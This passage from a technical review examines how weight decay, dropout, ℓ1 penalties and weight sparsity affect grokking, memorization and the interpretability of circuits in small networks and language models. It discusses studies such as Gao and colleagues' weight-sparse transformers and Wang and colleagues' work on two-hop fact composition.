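The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the dropout networks had no weight decay. Random starting weights contain every frequency at about the same strength. Weight decay removes the frequencies that a network doesn't use, but without it they can remain in the input weights indefinitely. The low Gini coefficients could therefore result from the absence of weight decay. In Doshi and colleagues' work with false labels, strong dropout made nearly all the neurons in their perceptron wave-like, which supports this explanation. Training the same transformer with both regularizers would help separate the two effects.

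### Waves without weight decay

Prieto and colleagues looked for waves in a network that had generalized without weight decay. The network had two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 using StableMax, their replacement for softmax. A few frequencies accounted for most of the strength of its output weights, much as in Nanda and colleagues' transformers. Prieto and colleagues call these "very superficial results", and they did not test how well a formula explained the network's outputs.

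Even so, the result shows that a network can concentrate its output weights on a few waves without weight decay. The architecture may be partly responsible, since other perceptrons also used only a few frequencies once they had a second hidden layer. Weight decay could still make the pattern cleaner. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the Gini coefficients rose sharply in the last phase of training, as the memorized part disappeared.

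### Readable in which terms?

The same weights can look simple in one basis, the set of terms used to describe them, and complicated in another. For example, a list of 113 weights, one for each input number, is easy to describe if only the weight for the number 5 is nonzero, but its Fourier transform then contains all 56 frequencies at equal strength. A list that forms a pure wave contains only one frequency but is nonzero for almost every number.

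A theorem about Fourier transforms quantifies this conflict. When p is prime, a list of p weights with n nonzero entries contains at least (p − n)/2 frequencies. For example, a list of 113 weights with ten nonzero entries contains at least 52 of the 56 frequencies.

An ℓ1 penalty can therefore make individual neurons look simpler while spreading the computation over more waves, whereas weight decay favors neither basis. It is unclear whether ℓ1 makes modular addition harder to read, because neither ℓ1 experiment on that task produced a general solution whose method is known.

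Sparse weights can also hide a dense computation when signals pass through a network several times. Four neurons in a ring have only 4 of the 16 possible connections, but within four steps a signal from any neuron can reach all of them. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) studied this in recurrent networks. The networks received 16 noisy values in four groups over five time steps, and had to output the group averages or combine them by subtraction, addition or multiplication. The researchers penalized the ℓ1 norm of the connections between hidden neurons on every task except multiplication.

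The trained hidden weights had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.24 with a map of how each input should affect each output in an ideal solution. The correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.99 when the weights along every path from an input to an output were multiplied together and the results added up, with longer paths given less weight.

This contrast comes partly from the method of comparison. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so even if a network kept the four groups perfectly separate, its weights might show no blocks until someone sorted the neurons. Inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so the path totals avoid this problem. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the path totals. The best of these had a lower test error than the best ℓ1 network on both tasks they tried, despite larger weights.

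### Features that share neurons

A neuron is harder to read if it helps to represent several features at once. A small linear network shows how regularizers could affect this sharing. Suppose the network uses 100 neurons to carry 100 features and then reconstructs them. In one arrangement, each neuron carries a single feature with a weight of 1. In another, each neuron carries all 100 features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, chosen so that interference between features cancels during reconstruction. Without noise, both arrangements reconstruct every feature perfectly.

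| | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared input weights | 100 | 100 |
| ℓ1 norm of input weights | 100 | 1,000 |
| Variance from dropout of 0.5, on the output for the one active feature | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance from dropout of 0.5, summed over all 100 outputs | 1 | 1 |

Weight decay does not favor storing each feature in its own neuron over spreading features across shared neurons, or the reverse, and neither does random noise of equal size on every neuron. An ℓ1 penalty strongly favors separate neurons. The effect of dropout depends on the loss. If errors on all outputs count equally, the two arrangements do equally well. If only the largest output matters, sharing is much safer because dropout erases a separately stored feature half the time, so dropout favors neurons that are harder to read.

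Even an ℓ1 penalty does not guarantee one feature per neuron. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and the penalty moves each of 100 features onto the neuron that responded most strongly to that feature at the start. About five pairs of features would then share a neuron by chance.

In real networks, activation functions can favor an arrangement when the penalty does not. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Weight decay alone would not separate frequencies this way in a linear network, but the separation is consistent with Morwani and colleagues' theorem that neurons with squared activations have the largest margin when each uses a single frequency.

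### Measures based on a known algorithm

The cosine formula describes an algorithm that researchers found in a network trained with weight decay. A network using a different algorithm would fit the formula poorly, even if that algorithm were simple. Part of weight decay's advantage in readability may therefore come from measuring readability by fit to this formula.

The Clock formula explained only about 75% of the variance in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network. The cosine formula explained about as much in the networks with a dropout rate of 0.2, so some of the remaining variance could follow a pattern that nobody tested. However, the Pizza method would not explain the low Gini coefficients of those networks, because it also relies on a few circles.

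Explained variance also doesn't measure whether a person understands the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats human interpretability as a separate question, to be answered with user studies or expert evaluation. It adds that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behavior under study. The measures are not directly comparable, but 71% to 89% would not be unusually low by that standard.

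### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured readability without assuming a particular algorithm. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each AdamW step they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, this limits the number of connections without penalizing their size. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations at each point in the network to zero.

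The team then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right option. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. Removing the circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

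The quote circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

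Circuit size also measures only one aspect of readability. Forcing each part of a circuit to take one of two values generally hurt performance less in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models had larger circuits. Some parts of the sparse circuits still mixed several concepts, especially on harder tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could explain a single weight. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

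To test a rule for where a weight matters, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its rule reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust description |
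|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. A nonzero weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a robust description as one in the dense model, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had none. The test also favors sparse models if dense ones are easier to describe in another basis. Even a successful description explains only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it.

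A readable circuit can also implement a rule that fails on many inputs. One of Gao and colleagues' models determines whether to close one or two levels of brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, the same as one among five. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists as if they were flat, and it did. Similarly, in the flip-flop experiments, sharper attention is easier to follow but did not remove the errors.

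### The same algorithm in a clearer form?

Sparse models may have small circuits because they learn different algorithms from dense models, or because they spread the same algorithms over fewer parts. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the algorithms are similar. Long nested lists caused errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability. The two kinds of model also tended to predict the same symbols poorly, with a correlation about as strong as between dense models with different random starts. This evidence is only suggestive, because different algorithms can fail on the same inputs.

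Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translated between their internal values. When they changed the signal for the quote type in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. But the training rewarded the two models for matching, so the experiment does not show that a sparse model trained on its own would learn the same algorithm as the dense model.

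Comparing circuits directly has produced ambiguous results. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

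A fixed tie-breaking rule can create overlap between unrelated networks. If all 1,024 heads had the same score and the rule picked the ten with the lowest index numbers, any two networks would share all ten. Two random selections of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Low overlap is also weak evidence that two networks use different algorithms, because they can use different heads for the same computation.

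## Do the findings carry over to language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small networks that learned arithmetic, grammar or invented languages. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that explaining grokking may do little for practical deep learning. They class it as an "edge case", a surprising effect that rarely appears in real applications, for several reasons:

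- Grokking usually occurs on small algorithmic datasets, and more data makes it weaker.
- Attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed.
- On other kinds of data, researchers produced it by greatly enlarging the starting weights.
- It looks more dramatic on a plot of accuracy than on a plot of loss.

The third point applies to Harwani, who enlarged the starting weights to get late generalization on handwritten digits and film reviews.

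Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that apply only to grokking, but they don't want researchers to stop studying grokking, which they value as a test for broader theories. One of their examples is Prieto and colleagues' work on softmax collapse.

Their objection mainly concerns the delay, which only makes memorizing and general solutions easier to tell apart. The more important questions for language models are whether they contain both kinds of solution and whether regularizers change the balance between them.

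### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task closer to the work of a language model. A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Their data described 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 stated facts. The training set contained all of these, plus some of the facts that can be inferred by combining two of them. They trained an eight-layer transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, using AdamW with λ = 0.1.

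When the training data had 7.2 inferred facts for every stated fact, the model fitted it in about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen inferred facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation by swapping internal values between inputs and watching how the output changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the intermediate entity (Michelle), and the upper layers look up the fact about her. Soon after the model fit its training data, it already represented the intermediate entity internally, but that representation had very little effect on the answer. This suggests that the model had stored most inferred facts as separate answers.

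They explain the switch by counting the facts each circuit must store. With N stated facts and φ inferred facts for each of them, a memorizing circuit stores N(1 + φ) facts. The two-step circuit stores at most 2N, because it needs one copy of the stated facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. The inferred facts in training came from 38,000 of the stated facts, so the two-step circuit stores at most 76,000 facts, while memorizing takes about 312,000 at φ = 7.2 and 722,000 at φ = 18. As this account predicts, the model generalized sooner at higher values of φ. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen facts before it had finished fitting the training data.

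The model also generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker decay. Both results fit the circuit efficiency explanation, although the number of stored facts is only a stand-in for the weight norm.

When Wang and colleagues added entities and kept the ratio φ fixed, the model did not generalize any earlier relative to fitting its training data. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and that theories of a critical dataset size need correcting. Their result conflicts with those theories less than they suggest, because in this design φ is proportional to the fraction of all possible inferred facts used in training. Each intermediate entity has about 19 facts available for the second step, so φ = 7.2 amounts to about 38% of the possible inferred facts, and φ = 18 to about 95%.

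### Where the rule stopped

The other 2,000 stated facts appeared in training, but never as part of an inferred fact. The model's accuracy on combinations of these facts stayed at zero for 2 million steps. The upper layers had no copy of the facts, because no training example required one. Weight decay could not have helped, since an unused copy would only increase the weight norm.

When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, both steps could draw on the same stored facts. The model then learned to combine the held-back facts too, though much more slowly than the others. On a different task, comparing an attribute such as age between two entities, the ordinary transformer succeeded on held-back facts without weight sharing, because it looks up both ages in the same layers and so needs only one copy of each fact.

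He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, kept the shared weights and the same amount of data. Their model fitted the training set in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to identify the intermediate entity in questions about held-back facts, but its answers stabilized only after a million steps. They then added training examples that used each held-back fact in both the first and the second position. With these examples, the model reached the same two-step method within 300,000 steps, so better coverage removed the need for most of the long training.

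In another run, the extra examples used held-back facts only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, but the correct intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers. He, Zhang and colleagues call this "fake" grokking. Their method reads internal values as if they were final outputs, so it could miss an entity that the model represents in some other form.

A further test, in which they taught the trained models 2,000 new facts, supports their interpretation. A model with the two-step circuit could often use a new fact immediately in the first step, but not in the second. The "fake" model memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, even though its accuracy on the original held-out questions was high.

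### Facts from Wikipedia

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried the same approach on questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only about 0.5 inferred facts per stated fact, and they estimate that slow generalization requires around 3.6. They show that if the links between entities are roughly random, the ratio for two-step questions cannot rise much above the average number of facts per entity. The invented data had 20 facts per entity, but real collections usually have far fewer.

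They therefore had a language model write additional stated and inferred facts, and trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for hundreds of thousands of steps. GPT-2 reached nearly 100% accuracy on questions that compare two entities. Even false additions often helped, because they gave the model more practice at combining facts. A model meant to answer real questions would presumably learn the falsehoods as well.

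This partly answers Jeffares and van der Schaar by showing that late generalization can occur with real facts, but the researchers had to change the data to produce it. In one version of the dataset, they also replaced the Wikipedia paragraphs with short entries such as "Paris, country, France", which are much more regular than prose.

### Grokking during pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model usually trains on the text about once, so it has little chance to memorize a fixed training set first and generalize later.

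Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for late generalization in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, by comparing ten checkpoints from its pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell below a threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and scientific questions.

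Li and colleagues paired groups of training texts with similar test questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had leveled off. In the mathematics groups they show, this delay was longer for texts whose loss leveled off later. The whole model did not generalize at once, and they call this pattern local grokking.

They also looked for a change inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small networks and a router selects a few of them for each input. Early in pretraining, most texts took nearly the same route through the experts. The routes then diverged, and after the loss had leveled off, they became more alike again, except in the final layer. The difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98.

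These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only the versions saved after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. For mathematics, the rank correlation of −0.9487 is exactly what four perfectly ordered versions with one tie would give. Almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the step number, would correlate strongly with accuracy over so few points.

The word "memorized" is also misleading here, because the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier work might count it as generalization. They found that the skills they tested improved later than next-token prediction on related text. They did not show that the model replaced stored answers with a rule, and they did not vary any regularizer.

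### Weight decay in large-scale training

If a model sees each text only once, weight decay has little memorization to prevent. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, where the gap between training and held-out loss was close to zero even without weight decay. Weight decay with a strength of λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.3 still gave a lower final training loss than training without it.

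They attribute the improvement to a higher effective learning rate. An update of length 0.01 turns a weight vector of length 1 about twice as far as a vector of length 2, so decay raises the effective rate by keeping the weights small. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of the models with decay. Its loss followed the same curve.

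The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, the model without weight decay became unstable. In a separate test with longer inputs and a higher learning rate, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed, while weight decay kept training stable.

By contrast, on image tasks with many passes through the data, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay improved test accuracy, but networks with the same final norm and training loss could still differ in test error. They conjecture that the improvement comes from random noise in the updates rather than from a small norm. In their account, weight decay keeps the training loss from reaching zero, which preserves the noise, and the noise favors solutions that generalize.

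Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied repetition in language models. They limited training to 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and λ together for each model size:

| Weights in the model | Passes through the data | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
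| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-weight model had a higher held-out loss than the 600-million-weight one. With tuned decay, loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit. It used a single coefficient to measure the harm from repeating data, and a weight decay of λ = 1 lowered that coefficient by about 70%.

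Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several 300-million-weight models, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.34. Giving each model less decay and more passes made it overfit more but lowered the estimated limit further, to 3.27, so strong decay was not always best. Noise may also help when data is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on randomly masked text reached a lower held-out loss than ordinary language models with the same settings.

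None of these results establishes that regularization changed the kind of solution the models learned. The loss curves matched by D'Angelo and colleagues suggest faster optimization, but the researchers did not compare the models' internal computations. The lower held-out loss in Kim and colleagues' models could mean that rules replaced stored text, but it could also mean that the models became less confident in their mistakes. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.1% to 1% lowers the loss on that word by 2.3, even if the model's first guess is still wrong. The regularized models and their averages also did better on simple benchmarks, but those scores don't show whether the models used rules or stored text.

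### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization in bits by comparing a trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 1 in 2⁸⁰, the trained model has memorized 20 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the passage at least as well as the trained model, the trained model has memorized none of it by this measure.

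Training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, shows how much they can memorize. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages while the dataset was small. Once the dataset contained more information than a model could store, memorization fell and the model relied more on general patterns. Held-out loss also showed double descent, starting around the point where the data exceeded capacity. They call the change grokking, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, which doesn't establish that a single model generalized long after fitting its training set.

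Networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, generalize while they still have plenty of spare capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* repeated the measurement on small transformers trained on random answers and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per weight. Each answer modulo 113 takes 6.8 bits, so the 3,831 training answers in Nanda and colleagues' main run amount to about 26,000 bits. At 0.78 bits per weight, their transformer of more than 200,000 weights could store at least 156,000 bits, about six times as much. This estimate is rough because the two transformers differ in design.

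Large language models, by contrast, have far more training text than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000. The true gap is smaller because text is compressible, but the model still cannot memorize most of its training text. Limited capacity can thus favor shared patterns without any explicit regularizer, though the model can still memorize some passages.

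### Many partial rules instead of one switch

In modular addition, few solutions lie between a lookup table and a rule that works for every pair of numbers. Language has many useful rules in between, such as a spelling pattern with a few exceptions. A language model could therefore improve by gradually merging narrow rules into broader ones.

In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) proposes a mechanism for this. A circuit that stores one answer is reinforced by a single training example, while updates from all the other examples tend to disrupt it. A circuit that handles two examples is reinforced twice as often. Over time, the broader circuit should absorb the narrower ones, and weight decay and noise should speed this up by weakening circuits that are rarely reinforced. A circuit counts as broader if it is right on more training examples, so it could still fail on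 new ones.

In a comment on Pope's post, Rohin Shah, later a coauthor of the circuit efficiency paper, agreed that most networks probably work this way. Shah argued that gradual merging produces the smooth loss curves of language models, and that grokking occurs only when a task has no steps between memorizing and learning the full rule.

Shah also suggested testing whether the last stage is a direct switch to one circuit, in which case a higher learning rate should speed it up. The results were inconsistent. In Tom Lieberum's runs, raising the rate tenfold shortened the switch on modular addition from about 1,700 steps to 150. Raising the rate never helped on permutations, and on modular division even a fivefold increase destroyed the progress made so far. Pope found that a fiftyfold increase sped up generalization while a tenfold one prevented it. Shah took these results as evidence against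 the direct switch.

Smooth loss curves don't rule out sudden learning either. If a model learned 1,000 rules at different times, and each suddenly lowered the average loss by 0.001, the average loss would appear to fall smoothly. The local delays that Li and colleagues report would be as consistent with this explanation as with gradual merging.

Evidence from inside models is more useful. He, Zhang and colleagues found that their model learned its two-step method early, on facts with plenty of examples, and then extended the same method to the held-back facts over a long period. The bracket-counting circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformer is another intermediate case, because it works on many unseen lists but fails on long ones.

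If language models contain such mixtures, a regularizer could change how much a model stores and how far its rules extend without causing a visible switch. Researchers could test whether stronger weight decay reduces the amount of stored text by training Kim and colleagues' 300-million-weight model at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.6, then applying Morris and colleagues' measure to both versions. They would still have to examine the circuits to find out whether broader rules had replaced the stored text.
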